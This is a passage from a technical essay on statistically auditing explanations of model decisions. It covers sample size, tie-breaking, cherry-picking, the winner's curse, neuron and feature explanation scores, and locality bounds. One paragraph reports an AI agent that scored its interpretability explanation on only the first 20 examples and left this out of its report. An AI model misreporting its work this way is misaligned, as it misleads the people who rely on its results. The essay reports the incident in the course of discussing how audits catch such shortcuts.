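A bigger sample would measure the 8% more precisely but would not reveal whether the provider is steering its choice among tied candidates. To detect that, the auditor has to look at which features the explanations change. If the provider has stated a tie-breaking rule, the auditor can check whether it picks the reported candidate. If not, the auditor can count how often the reported candidates change a forbidden feature. Suppose that for each of the ten people, half of the tied candidates change a forbidden feature, and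 the provider never reports one of those. A tie-breaking rule unrelated to these features would produce that pattern about once in 1,000 audits. So the same ten instances that pass the check on the number of changes can contain strong evidence of a hidden preference. That evidence is a good reason to ask how the provider breaks ties, though it doesn't prove that the provider broke its stated criterion.

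### Taking the instances that come first

Both of the auditor's samples were the first rows in the file. This does no harm if row order is unrelated to explanation quality, but the auditor may not know whether it is. The 42% figure holds only for a random sample.

Suppose a bank files its 20,000 rejection letters by date, and the 600 bad explanations all date from December, after a software update. An auditor who reads the letters in order from January will find no failures in the first 50 or the first 1,000, while a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 30.

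The same shortcut appears in research on how models work internally. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a 2026 review, notes that many findings in this field rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which raises concerns about cherry-picking. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to explain how a language model predicts acronyms and then score its explanation using a correlation. The agent computed the score on only the first 20 examples and did not mention this in its report. An automated checker found the discrepancy because it followed the instructions and used the whole dataset.

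The remedy is cheap. Once the auditor has a full list of instances, a random number generator can choose among them.

### Choosing the winner on the sample that scores it

Suppose a company tries 20 explanation methods, each of which would pass the check on exactly 70% of all instances. It tests them on 25 instances and presents the best one. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 86%. With 1,000 instances, the best will score about 73%. No method is really better than the others, so the winner owes its lead to luck, and luck matters less in a large sample. (The calculation treats the 20 results as independent. If the methods tend to fail on the same instances, the gap is smaller.)

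A certificate can be misleading if the company tests several methods and shows the auditor only the best one. A method that fails on 30% of instances has only a 3.3% chance of failing three times or fewer in 25. An auditor who sees three failures in 25 can therefore rule out a 30% failure rate with 95% confidence, provided that the company tried only one method. If it tried 20 such methods, there is a 49% chance that at least one does this well and gets a certificate it doesn't deserve. An auditor who sees only that method cannot tell that this has happened.

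This is an instance of the winner's curse. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani and Bastani (2026) looked at 55 papers from *Management Science* that used data to choose a policy and then estimated its benefit. All but two relied on a method with this flaw. In Bastani and Bastani's tests, such methods produced estimated gains of around 60% even when the true effect was zero.

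The usual remedy is to choose the winner on one set of instances and score it on another. In the example, the winner's score would fall back to about 70%. Bastani and Bastani warn that splitting the data is not enough when an estimated model supplies the outcomes. For an explanation audit, this suggests checking the fresh instances against the provider's actual model rather than an imitation of it.

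*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of unstable winners. The paper examines sparse autoencoders, which break down the activity inside a language model into thousands of separate features. One language model writes an explanation of each feature, such as "mentions of rivers", and another scores how well the explanation predicts when the feature is active. Researchers then often pick the features with the best scores for closer study.

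The team repeated the scoring with new random draws of example texts from the same collection. For three of their four scores, the top 10 or 20 features on one draw overlapped with those on another about as much as two random selections would, or less. The average scores looked stable, so anyone who checked only the averages would have missed the problem. Rewording the explanations while keeping the same texts changed the top features far less. For two of the scores on one model, the overlap in the top 10 was more than 40 times the chance level.

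An auditor can easily adapt the test that van der Ben and colleagues propose, which repeats the scoring on several random draws and compares the overlap between the top-ranked items with the overlap expected by chance. They treat anything less than twice the chance level as a failure. They also require lasting differences between features to account for at least half of the variation in scores. Passing both thresholds shows that the scores are repeatable, but not that the explanations are right.

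### A limit on the winner's luck

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a mathematical limit on the gap between a winner's score and its true quality, for neurons in image models. A neuron is a small unit of a network that produces a number, its activation, for each image. To explain a neuron, researchers take a list of concepts, such as "dog" or "signage", and measure how well each matches the neuron on a set of images. The best match becomes the explanation. The winner is chosen by highest score, as it was among the 20 methods, but the list may contain 20,000 candidates.

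The result requires a finite list of concepts and images drawn independently at random from the population that the explanation is about. The first condition is usually easy to meet, but taking the first rows of the dataset does not meet the second.

Suppose the score is accuracy, which is the share of images on which the concept and the neuron agree (both present or both absent). For a single concept and *n* images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. The measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)) or more with probability at most δ. To cover a list of |*C*| concepts, divide the permitted error probability equally, so that each concept gets δ/|*C*|. The chance that any of them exceeds its limit is then at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every score on the list, including the winner's, lies within

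*r* = √( ln(2|*C*|/δ) / (2*n*) )

of its true value. It follows that the winner is at most 2*r* worse than the truly best concept, since the winner's score may be too high by *r* and the best concept's too low by *r*.

With δ at 5%, the formula gives these values:

| Candidates | Largest error with 25 instances | With 1,000 instances | Instances needed for an error of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
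| 1 | 27 points | 4.3 points | 738 |
| 20 | 37 points | 5.8 points | 1,337 |
| 1,000 | 46 points | 7.3 points | 2,120 |
| 20,000 | 52 points | 8.2 points | 2,719 |

To halve the error, the auditor needs four times as many instances. But going from 20 candidates to 20,000 only about doubles the number needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. An auditor who doesn't know exactly how many methods a provider tried can therefore guess high without needing many more instances. The limit is also conservative. For 20 methods and 25 instances it is 37 points, while the average gap in the earlier example was 16.

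For some scores, the number of images overstates how much information the sample contains. AUROC, a popular score, measures how well the neuron's activation separates images that contain the concept from images that don't. If one image in 1,000 contains the concept, 10,000 images include only about ten examples, and the formula's effective sample size is about ten. In the team's simulations with a concept this rare, AUROC was much less precise than accuracy.

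That is a poor reason to prefer accuracy, because an auditor can measure it very precisely here and still learn almost nothing about the concept. In this simulation the neuron was active on 5% of images, and the concept agreed with the neuron on 95.08% of all images. A concept that never applied to any image would have agreed on 95%.

Yan and colleagues also simulated choosing the best of 1,000 candidate concepts, repeating the simulation 1,000 times. The shortfall between the chosen concept and the best one was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as the formula predicts. They then labelled real neurons using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. One neuron's four labels were "merchandising", "slogan", "signage" and "signage". They judged that the labels described the neurons better as the sample grew, but showed only a few examples.

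They also suggest a bootstrap stability test, which needs no new images. The auditor resamples the existing images 100 times and counts how often the same concept wins. With the labelling method NetDissect, the most frequent winner came first in an average of 91.3% of rounds in one image model but only 27.8% in another, so the second model's labels are clearly unstable.

The test comes with a formula for the probability that a short list of frequently winning concepts includes the right one. I would not put that probability in a certificate, because the formula's proof assumes the 100 resamples are independent, but they all share whatever is unusual about the original images.

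### Checking only the strongest responses

A common way to check a neuron's explanation is to collect the inputs that activate it most and ask people whether the explanation fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this check can pass an explanation that is too broad. Its example uses six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that responds only to the dogs and the cat. The right explanation is "pet", but "animal" also gets a perfect score because it fits every picture that activates the neuron. The mistake shows up only on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are left out of the check because they don't activate the neuron.

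More pictures of the same kind don't help. An auditor could check 10,000 strongly activating pictures, all of pets, and the explanation "animal" would still score 100%.

To test how often scores miss overly broad explanations, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons with known concepts and attached each concept to random extra inputs until it covered twice as many. A sensible score should drop when this happens, but the score based only on strong activations didn't drop for any of the neurons. In a second test, they made the explanations too narrow by removing half of each concept's labels, and the same score correctly dropped for 98.7% of neurons.

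Adding some random inputs, as several well-known studies of language models have done, may not be enough to expose explanations that are too broad. The team tested this with 25 of the strongest activations and 25 random inputs, scoring each explanation by its correlation with the neuron's activity. With too-broad explanations, the score fell for only 60% of neurons. It fell for 99.9% when they computed the same correlation on inputs that they hadn't selected by activation.

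Twenty-five random inputs are too few to test an explanation of a rare concept. Suppose the true concept covers one input in 1,000 and the explanation also wrongly covers a different one in 1,000. A sample of 25 random inputs has only about a 2.5% chance of including a wrongly covered one. An auditor may deliberately favour some inputs, but then has to weight the results to correct for it, as in importance sampling.

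Five of the 18 scores in the study passed both tests. The team regards passing as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a score is reliable. They advise evaluating explanations on data not used to generate them, which also guards against the winner's curse.

Strong activations can also make a feature look more dependable than it is. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used language models to write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. Many features that looked easy to interpret often failed to respond to the new texts, even though human judges confirmed that the texts were similar.

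*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, appeared to respond to different things in different collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or bag. An explanation based on only one of these collections would have failed on the other two.

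Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of sentences that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. In another 11 random sets, one of the two annotators saw a pattern, which suggests that people find patterns readily. Across four text collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

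The patterns in each set were mostly real, but they came largely from how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A test on random directions, with no neuron involved, confirmed this when annotators agreed on a pattern in 27 of 33 sets. The four collections also occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so the most extreme sentences differ from one collection to another. This is why a small sample from Wikipedia revealed the problem when a larger sample from Quora would not have.

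### A different population

An explanation method can also do worse on a larger sample because the larger sample contains a different mix of people. Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated this with the Adult dataset. They assigned each person to a first group with probability 0.75 if the person earned at most $50,000 and 0.25 if the person earned more. Everyone else went into a second group. The two groups had different mixes of incomes, but the model and the explanation methods stayed the same.

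The researchers then measured each method's consistency, the chance that two people with the same explanation also get the same prediction. All four methods scored differently in the two groups. The most consistent method in the first group was Anchors (0.934), which explains a prediction by a rule. In the second it was SHAP (0.885), which gives each feature a weight. A company that chose its method based on the first group would have chosen the wrong one for the second, however many people it had tested.

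A change in the mix of cases can also raise the failure rate, even if no individual explanation gets worse. Suppose a bank's explanations fail for 2% of small loans and 12% of large ones. If 90% of applications are for small loans, the overall failure rate is 3%. If the bank expands and half of applications are for large loans, the rate rises to 7%. A certificate that correctly reported last year's rate would then understate this year's.

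Populations may differ even when they look alike. Van der Ben and colleagues compared two large collections of general web text, the Pile and C4. On one of their scores, the ten best-explained features in each collection overlapped less than chance would predict. The same score was also unstable between random draws from a single collection, so it is hard to tell how much of the low overlap reflects a real difference between the two. An auditor has to measure that instability before attributing the low overlap to a difference between populations.

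### Telling the causes apart

An auditor can usually separate these causes with a second sample chosen for that purpose. Several may be present at once, as in the audit that opened this section, where ties kept the failure rate down to 8%, the sample was small, and the auditor took the first rows.

| Cause | Symptom | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The small sample's confidence interval includes the failure rate found in the larger one. | Draw several more random samples of the small size. Some contain failures and some don't, with no pattern. |
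| Ties | Many candidates share the top score, and the reported ones avoid certain features. | Score the same instances with a criterion that rarely ties. Many more of the reported explanations now rank below the best. |
| Convenience sampling | Failures cluster in one part of the file. | Compare the first rows with a random draw from the same file. |
| Choosing the winner on the scoring sample | The winner's score drops on new instances, while the average over all the candidates stays about the same. | Repeat the contest on a new random draw. A different candidate often wins. |
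| Checking only the strongest responses | A much broader explanation scores just as well. | Test inputs that fit the explanation, whether or not they activate the neuron. |
| A different population | Random samples from the same group agree with each other, but the groups differ. | Compute the failure rate separately for each group, then combine the rates using the new mix. |

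## Explanations that can only be checked against many other instances

An auditor who can query the model can check a counterfactual explanation without looking at other cases, by submitting the altered application. A general reason, such as "You were rejected because your income is below €30,000", is harder to check because it implies that everyone else below €30,000 would be rejected too. The auditor cannot verify this from the applicant's file alone and needs the decisions on other people to whom the reason applies. If the reason is narrow, a sample may include very few of them.

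Explanations that make no claim about other cases are easier to check, but they reveal less. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. A counterfactual explanation gives the model's decision at one more input. They prove that this is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because it rules out almost nothing about the model's behaviour elsewhere. The same holds for the model's gradient at one point, which shows how the output responds to tiny changes there. A gradient becomes informative if the provider attests that it holds throughout a region around the case, but the auditor then has to check that claim about other cases.

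### Consistency and sufficiency

The consistency and sufficiency scores of Dasgupta and colleagues measure such claims. To state them exactly, write *f*(*x*) for the model's prediction on case *x* and *e*(*x*) for its explanation, and let *x*′ be another case drawn at random from the population. Then

consistency at *x* = P( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*) )

sufficiency at *x* = P( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*) applies to *x*′ ).

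Averaging either one over all cases gives a score for the whole explanation system.

One of their examples is a 38-year-old man in the Adult census data who works in farming or fishing. The Anchors method explained the prediction that he earns at most $50,000 by a rule with three conditions: no more than a high-school education, no capital gains, and a census weight of at most 116,736. In the test data, 53 people received exactly this rule as their explanation, and all 53 had the same prediction, so the estimated consistency is 1.0. The rule applied to 1,690 people, most of whom had received a different explanation. Of these, 1,655 had the same prediction, so the estimated sufficiency is 0.98.

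A high consistency score does not make an explanation useful, since an explanation that only repeated the decision would be perfectly consistent. SHAP also has perfect consistency by construction. Its feature weights always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two people with identical weights must get the same output.

To estimate consistency from a sample, the auditor takes each instance, finds the other instances with the same explanation, and records the share of them with the same prediction. An instance whose explanation matches no other scores zero. The estimate is the average of these scores. Suppose the sample has five letters. Three say "low income", and of these, two are rejections and one is an approval. The other two letters each have a reason that appears in no other letter. The two "low income" rejections score ½ each, because one of the two other "low income"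 letters has the same prediction. The remaining three letters score zero, so the estimate is 0.2.

Scoring unmatched instances as zero makes the estimate too low on average. Dasgupta and colleagues bound its mean squared error by

4/*n* + ( Σ *p*(π) e^(−(*n*−1) *q*(π)) )²,

where the sum runs over all explanations π, *p*(π) is the share of cases that receive π, and *q*(π) is the share to which it applies. (For consistency the two are equal.) The first term bounds the variance, and the second bounds the squared bias. Each exponential is roughly the chance that an instance with explanation π finds no match among the other *n* − 1.

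The variance term depends only on *n*, but the bias also depends on the number of distinct explanations. With *K* equally common explanations, the bias is at most about e^(−*n*/*K*). Reducing that bound to 0.1 takes about 2.3 × *K* instances, so ten times as many explanations require ten times as many instances.

The bound is less safe for sufficiency than for consistency. Its proof assumes that replacing one instance can change the estimate by at most 4/*n*, but for sufficiency a single instance can be the only match for all the others. Suppose every explanation applies only to its own case and to one unusual applicant, and all predictions agree. The true sufficiency is 1, but the estimate is close to 1 if the sample includes that applicant and 0 if it doesn't.

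### When explanations rarely repeat

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the estimator on decision trees, in which a path of yes-or-no questions leads to a prediction at a leaf. They used the same tree as both the model and the explanation, with the path serving as the reason, so the true consistency and sufficiency were exactly 1.0. The estimator needed very few instances for an accurate estimate on a tree with 64 leaves. On a tree with 2,048 leaves, it needed 4,300 instances to reach an average estimate of 0.9, close to the 4,700 that the 2.3 × *K* approximation gives. Their general guarantee requires far more instances. For a mean squared error of ε, it requires *K* × (12/ε) × ln(3/ε), or 14 million for the larger tree at the same accuracy.

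In another test, they trained a simple model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and compared four ways of explaining its predictions by highlighting words. The scores are averages over five samples of 1,000 reviews:

| Method | What it highlights | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency | Distinct explanations per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | The word with the most weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 500 |
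| Anchors | Words that appear to settle the prediction | 0.54 | 0.61 | 440 |
| First Word | The first word of the text | 0.37 | 0.48 | 390 |
| All Words | The whole text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,000 |

(The paper describes the last column as the share of reviews with a unique explanation. But if half the reviews had no match, Top Coefficient could not score above 0.5, so the column presumably counts distinct explanations.)

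All Words has a true consistency and sufficiency of 1.0, because two reviews with identical text get the same prediction. Its estimated scores are zero only because no text appears twice. The estimate for First Word must also be too low. With two possible predictions, true consistency cannot fall below 0.5, since even in an evenly split group, two reviews picked at random get the same prediction half the time. The estimator therefore ranks First Word, which ignores the model, above All Words, which is perfectly consistent but useless.

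An auditor can avoid misreading such scores by also reporting the share of instances without a match. On average, the true consistency lies between the estimate and the estimate plus that share. For All Words, this range is 0 to 1, which correctly shows that the sample contains no information about its consistency.

Rounding the explanations creates more matches. On the Adult data, SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02 with the original weights, 0.11 with two decimal places and 0.95 with one. No single kind of rounding worked everywhere. On a dataset of chess positions, one decimal place still gave 0.0, while keeping only the sign of each weight gave 0.33. After rounding, the auditor is also no longer checking the claim the provider made. A score of 0.95 means that people with roughly the same weights usually get the same prediction. If the auditor tries several kinds of rounding and reports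 the best, the winner's curse applies here too.

If no explanation repeats in the sample, no estimator can measure consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with two explainers for a model that makes one prediction for half of an infinite set of cases and another for the other half. The first explainer gives every case a unique explanation, so its consistency is 1. The second sorts the cases into pairs with opposite predictions and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5, the worst possible value. To tell the explainers apart, an auditor would have to draw both members of some pair. The chance of that in a finite sample from an infinite population is zero, so the auditor would see only unmatched explanations from either explainer.

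The proof holds only for an infinite population. If a bank's 20,000 rejections and approvals formed 10,000 such pairs, a random sample of about 345 letters would have a 95% chance of including both members of at least one pair. A sample this small is enough because it contains nearly 60,000 pairs of letters, any of which could be a match.

### Explanations that cover a region

Explanations that never repeat can still overlap. If one applicant's letter covers incomes from €20,000 to €30,000 and another's covers €22,000 to €33,000, both make claims about people earning between €22,000 and €30,000. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg build their theory on such overlaps. They treat an explanation as a local region *R* around the case and a simple rule *g* meant to match the model there. Anchors gives a box and a constant prediction. Gradient methods implicitly give a ball around the case and a linear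 rule, which splits the ball along a flat boundary. SHAP doesn't fit this definition because it is unclear which region its weights describe.

In this notation, an explanation's local loss is

*L*(*x*) = P( *g*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′), given that *x*′ lies in *R* ).

The explainability loss is the failure rate, meaning the share of cases for which *L*(*x*) is at least γ. The local mass of an explanation is the probability that a random case lies in its region, and the locality, λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation. A region containing only the applicant would give a local loss of zero but be uninformative, while a region containing every possible applicant would require the simple rule to replace the whole model.

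The auditor has only *n* random cases, with their decisions and explanations, and cannot query the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an algorithm for estimating the failure rate:

1. Set aside *m* of the cases to audit, and keep the rest as checking points.
2. For each audited case, find the checking points that lie in its region. If there are fewer than *k*, skip the case.
3. Compute the share of those checking points on which the explanation and the model disagree. Count a failure if the share is above γ.
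4. Report the failures as a share of the cases not skipped.

The numbers *m* and *k* depend on two tolerances and a permitted error probability δ. The first tolerance, ε₁, allows for local losses close to the threshold. With γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.5, the algorithm has to count explanations with a local loss above 15% as failures and those below 5% as passes, and may count those in between either way. The second tolerance, ε₂, is the permitted error in the final failure rate. The formulas are

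*m* = (61/ε₂²) × ln(12/δ)

*k* = ln(176/(ε₂δ)) / (2γ²ε₁²).

If ε₂ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the auditor needs 33,432 audited cases and 2,094 checking points in each region. At a locality of 0.001, only one checking point in 1,000 lands in the smallest region, so the auditor needs over 2 million checking points in total.

Some of this comes from cautious proofs. An auditor who somehow knew every local loss exactly could estimate the failure rate to within 10 points from about 185 random cases instead of 33,432. In the other direction, 2.1 million checking points would put 2,094 in the smallest region only on average. The proof uses about 36 million to make a shortfall unlikely, but an ordinary binomial calculation shows that 2.3 million is enough. The main cost is the factor 1/λ, and tidier proofs don't remove it from this algorithm. Ignoring smaller terms, the total grows as

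1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²).

An auditor with too few checking points should report how many cases the algorithm skipped. The algorithm skips the cases with the smallest regions, so a provider could otherwise keep its worst explanations out of the estimate by making their regions tiny.

An audit of a fixed list of cases never needs more cases than the list contains. A region with a local mass of 0.001 contains 20 of the bank's 20,000 applicants, and an auditor who has all 20,000 decisions can calculate the region's local loss exactly. The figure of 2 million applies to a claim that also covers future applicants.

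### Why a better algorithm would not remove the cost

An auditor learns about a region only from the cases that land in it. An auditor with two or three cases in each of many regions can't get around this by combining them, however cleverly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this in their lower bound by constructing two situations that have different failure rates but produce identical data.

A small version of their construction has two populations of regions. An explanation fails if its local loss is at least 10%.

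| Population | Local loss in each quarter of the regions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% | 50% |
| Second | 3.7%, 10%, 10%, 16.3% | 75% |

Before rounding, the two lists of losses have the same average, average square and average cube. If a region contains at most three sampled cases, the probability of any pattern of agreement and disagreement among them depends only on these three averages. So an auditor with at most three cases in each region cannot tell the populations apart, no matter how many regions the sample covers. A fourth case in some region would provide some evidence to distinguish them.

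The full proof uses longer lists. It divides the space of inputs into boxes, each with a probability between λ and 4λ, and every explanation is that the model gives the same prediction throughout its box. The disagreements are scattered at random among many tiny cells in the box. With both tolerances at 2%, the lists have 12 entries, and the two situations look identical until some box holds 12 sampled cases, which takes a very large sample if λ is small.

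Writing ε for the larger of the two tolerances, the theorem applies to any auditor who receives at most

*c*₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − *c*₁ε))

cases, where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are fixed constants. For every such auditor there is a model and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least one third. As the tolerances shrink, the dependence on λ approaches 1/λ, as in the algorithm.

The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, so it doesn't cover the example with 2 million checking points. One algorithm needs that many, but a better one might need fewer. Even where the theorem applies, its lower bound is far below the number the algorithm needs. With γ at 0.1, both tolerances at 2% and a locality of one in 10,000, the constants in the proof rule out audits of up to 44 cases, while the algorithm needs about 15 billion. The lower bound becomes prohibitively large only at much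 smaller localities, such as one in a billion, where it is about 700,000.

The result is also a worst case, because the model in the proof flips its predictions at random between neighbouring cells, which few real credit models would do. An auditor who knows that the model is smoother may need less data.

Locality can be too pessimistic, because a single tiny region brings it close to zero even if nearly every explanation covers thousands of people. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) instead use the largest number of cases that can be chosen so that none lies in another's region. If this number is at most α, then the share of cases whose regions have a probability of λ or less is at most 2λα. With α at 100, at most 2% of cases can have a region with a probability of one in 10,000 or less. The auditor could exclude those cases and report the exclusion.

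Bressan and colleagues prove sample sizes that grow with counts of separate cases, not with 1/λ. Their results apply directly to explanations that claim one constant prediction, such as Anchors, but the extension to linear rules is still open. They regard their work as supporting the pessimistic conclusion, since a high-dimensional space can contain a great many small, separate regions.

### How small the regions are

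Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that regions can be very small even for a simple model. Their example has three concentric spheres of almost equal radius in *d* dimensions. A random case is equally likely to lie on any sphere. The model predicts −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two. Every explanation is a ball and a linear rule. They prove that, for any case on the outer sphere, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−*d*).

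This is because the spheres curve, while the boundary of a linear rule is flat. A ball with more than this mass cuts out matching caps from at least two neighbouring spheres. The proof pairs each point on one cap with the point directly above it on the next sphere. The model's outputs differ on the two points, but the flat boundary separates them only in a narrow band. The proof shows that the rule gets both points right for at most a third of the pairs, so it is wrong on at least a third of the points in the two caps. These caps hold at least half of the ball's mass, so the local loss is at least 1/6.

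(One step of the printed proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. It takes a cap reaching 60° from its centre to cover at most 3^(1−*d*) of the sphere. In five dimensions such a cap covers 15.6%, not at most 1.2%. The conclusion survives, because the gaps between the spheres are so thin that a flat boundary also fails on the smaller caps that a correct calculation gives.)

With ten dimensions, the local mass is at most one in 19,683, so getting 2,094 checking points per region would take about 41 million cases. With 20 dimensions, it would take 2.4 trillion cases.

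The example depends on the kind of explanation. The model's prediction depends only on the distance from the centre, so a rule stated in terms of that distance would describe the model everywhere with no loss. The theorem shows that a linear explanation may have to be limited to a tiny region, but not that every faithful explanation must be.

There is less evidence from practice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of image classifiers are extremely local, because a map of important pixels fits one picture and would hardly apply to another. They did not measure this. They consider Anchors auditable on tables with few columns, and the farm worker's rule supports that view. The rule covered about 10% of the test records, so getting 2,094 checking points in that region would take only about 21,000 cases. A looser rule for the same man covered over 40%, with a sufficiency of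 0.95 instead of 0.98.

An honest provider may also have good reasons for choosing small regions, which tend to make explanations more accurate as well as harder to audit. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), both the guaranteed and the measured accuracy improved as the explanations became more local, except on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants.

Large regions also help the provider. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) found that explanations fitted to a limited dataset carry over to new cases better when their regions overlap. When regions are tiny, each explanation rests on very few data points. In its experiments with neural networks on standard regression datasets, fairly wide regions overlapped substantially without making the explanations much less accurate. The paper's bounds on error for new cases become too large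 to be useful in high dimensions, where the audit also needs the most test instances.

### Catching a grossly false explainer

Showing that explanations are badly wrong is much easier than estimating their failure rate precisely. Suppose there are 1,000 separate regions, and a sampled applicant has a probability of 0.001 of falling in each one. Every explanation claims that all applicants in its region get the same decision, but the decisions in every region are split evenly at random. Two sampled applicants from the same region with different decisions disprove the explanation for that region.

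A sample of *n* applicants contains about *n*²/2 pairs. Each pair shares a region with probability λ, and the two decisions then differ half the time, so the expected number of contradictions is about *n*²λ/4. The chance of seeing none falls to 5% when this number reaches 3, which gives

*n* ≈ √(12/λ) ≈ 3.5/√λ.

At a locality of 0.001, that is about 110 applicants, compared with over 2 million for the estimation algorithm. At one in a million, it is about 3,500, compared with 2 billion. Fewer applicants are needed for the same reason as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. The auditor needs only two cases in the same region, whichever region that is, rather than several in a particular one.

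The auditor needs more applicants if fewer of the explanations are false. If decisions are evenly split in only 5% of the regions and the explanations are correct in the rest, the auditor needs about 490 applicants. The number also rises if the provider makes a weaker claim, such as that at least 95% of each explanation's region gets the stated decision. Two applicants from the same region can then get different decisions up to 9.5% of the time even if the claim is true. To distinguish this from an even split, the auditor needs about 13 pairs that share a region, which takes around 200 applicants.

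This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns failure rates that differ slightly and local losses close to the threshold. Finding no contradictions among 110 applicants rules out an explainer that is wrong half the time everywhere, but provides little evidence about one with a local loss of 15%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants who only compare letters can never guarantee that the explanations are trustworthy. That seems right in high dimensions, but a few hundred applicants could still expose a provider whose explanations are mostly invented, if the letters state which cases they cover.

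### Querying the model inside a region

For any given explanation, most of the 2 million checking points are useless because they fall outside its region. An auditor who may query the model can instead choose inputs inside the region and compare the model's predictions with the explanation's rule. The number of queries needed then doesn't depend on the locality.

For example, the auditor could draw 60 explanations at random and make 300 queries in the region of each. An explanation fails if the model disagrees with it on more than 30 of the 300, and the provider passes only if none of the 60 fail. An explanation with a local loss of 15% would pass about 1% of the time. If 5% of a provider's explanations have a local loss of 15% or more, the provider would pass less than 5% of the time. A provider whose explanations all have a local loss of 5% or less would pass about 99% of the time. The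 audit takes 18,000 queries, whether the regions cover a tenth of the population or a billionth.

This plan certifies that bad explanations are rare, while the earlier algorithm estimates how common they are. Queries also make estimation practical, since even at the cautious figure of 2,094 checking points per region, 185 explanations would take fewer than 400,000 queries at any locality.

The auditor still has to find suitable inputs. Local loss is defined over the people in the region, in their actual proportions. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest rejection sampling, drawing cases from the population and discarding those outside the region. At a local mass of 0.001, finding 300 inputs takes about 300,000 cases, so the factor 1/λ returns. But the search requires no decisions or explanations, and the same pool of cases can serve all 60 regions. A regulator with a large file of past applications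 could do this easily, though no file would be large enough at a locality of one in a billion.

The alternative is to make up inputs that satisfy the explanation's conditions. This is quick, but it can give the wrong answer even if the auditor knows the model perfectly. Suppose a region contains salaried and self-employed applicants, and the explanation is right about the salaried ones and wrong about the self-employed ones. If 5% of real applicants in the region are self-employed, the local loss is 5%. An auditor who makes up equal numbers of each would measure 50%. Bressan and colleagues prove more generally that in some cases no finite sample is guaranteed to give accurate regional averages, even when the model is fully known, because the averages also depend on how the population is distributed.

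The problem is worst for images. When Anchors explains an image classifier, it tests its rule on pictures made by superimposing parts of the original on other images. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that these pictures are completely unrealistic. An explanation can be right about nearly all of them and still be wrong about the photographs people submit.

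## When run-to-run variation hides selection

By querying the model, an auditor can test the explanations a provider handed over, but not the ones it discarded. Suppose a bank runs its explanation software 50 times on all 20,000 rejected applicants, each time with a different random seed, and sends out the letters from the run that mentions gender least often. An auditor who repeats that run with the stated seed gets the same letters. Checking 5,000 of them instead of 50 doesn't help reveal the selection, because they all come from the run the bank chose.

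The auditor might hope that the chosen run has a noticeably worse quality score, such as a higher average number of changed features. But honest runs differ from each other too. If the auditor scores *n* random instances from a run, then

variance of the run's mean score = σ²(run) + σ²(instance)/*n*.

The first term measures how much the true average differs from run to run. The second comes from which instances the auditor happened to draw, and it is the only one that shrinks as *n* grows.

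For example, let the standard deviation between runs be 0.2 changed features and the standard deviation between instances be 1. Selection raises the average by 0.1. To have an 80% chance of noticing this at the 5% significance level, an auditor who compares a group of selected runs with a group of ordinary ones needs

runs per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / 0.1²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the cut-offs of the normal distribution for the 5% level and the 80% chance.

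| Instances per run | Variance of a run's mean | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.140 | 220 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 79 |
| 500 | 0.042 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 63 |
| No limit | 0.040 | 63 |

The auditor needs about 63 runs per group, however many instances each run has, but the provider discloses only one. An auditor with the code can produce as many ordinary runs as needed and learn their mean and spread exactly. Even then, a single disclosed run that is 0.1 worse than average would look unusual only 8% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest run.

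Scoring every run on the same instances helps a little. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares game-playing agents, separates the effect of the training seed from the difficulty of each game map, how well particular seeds suit particular maps, and chance in repeated play. When every run uses the same maps, a hard map lowers all the scores alike, so its difficulty doesn't affect the comparison, but the effect of the seed remains.

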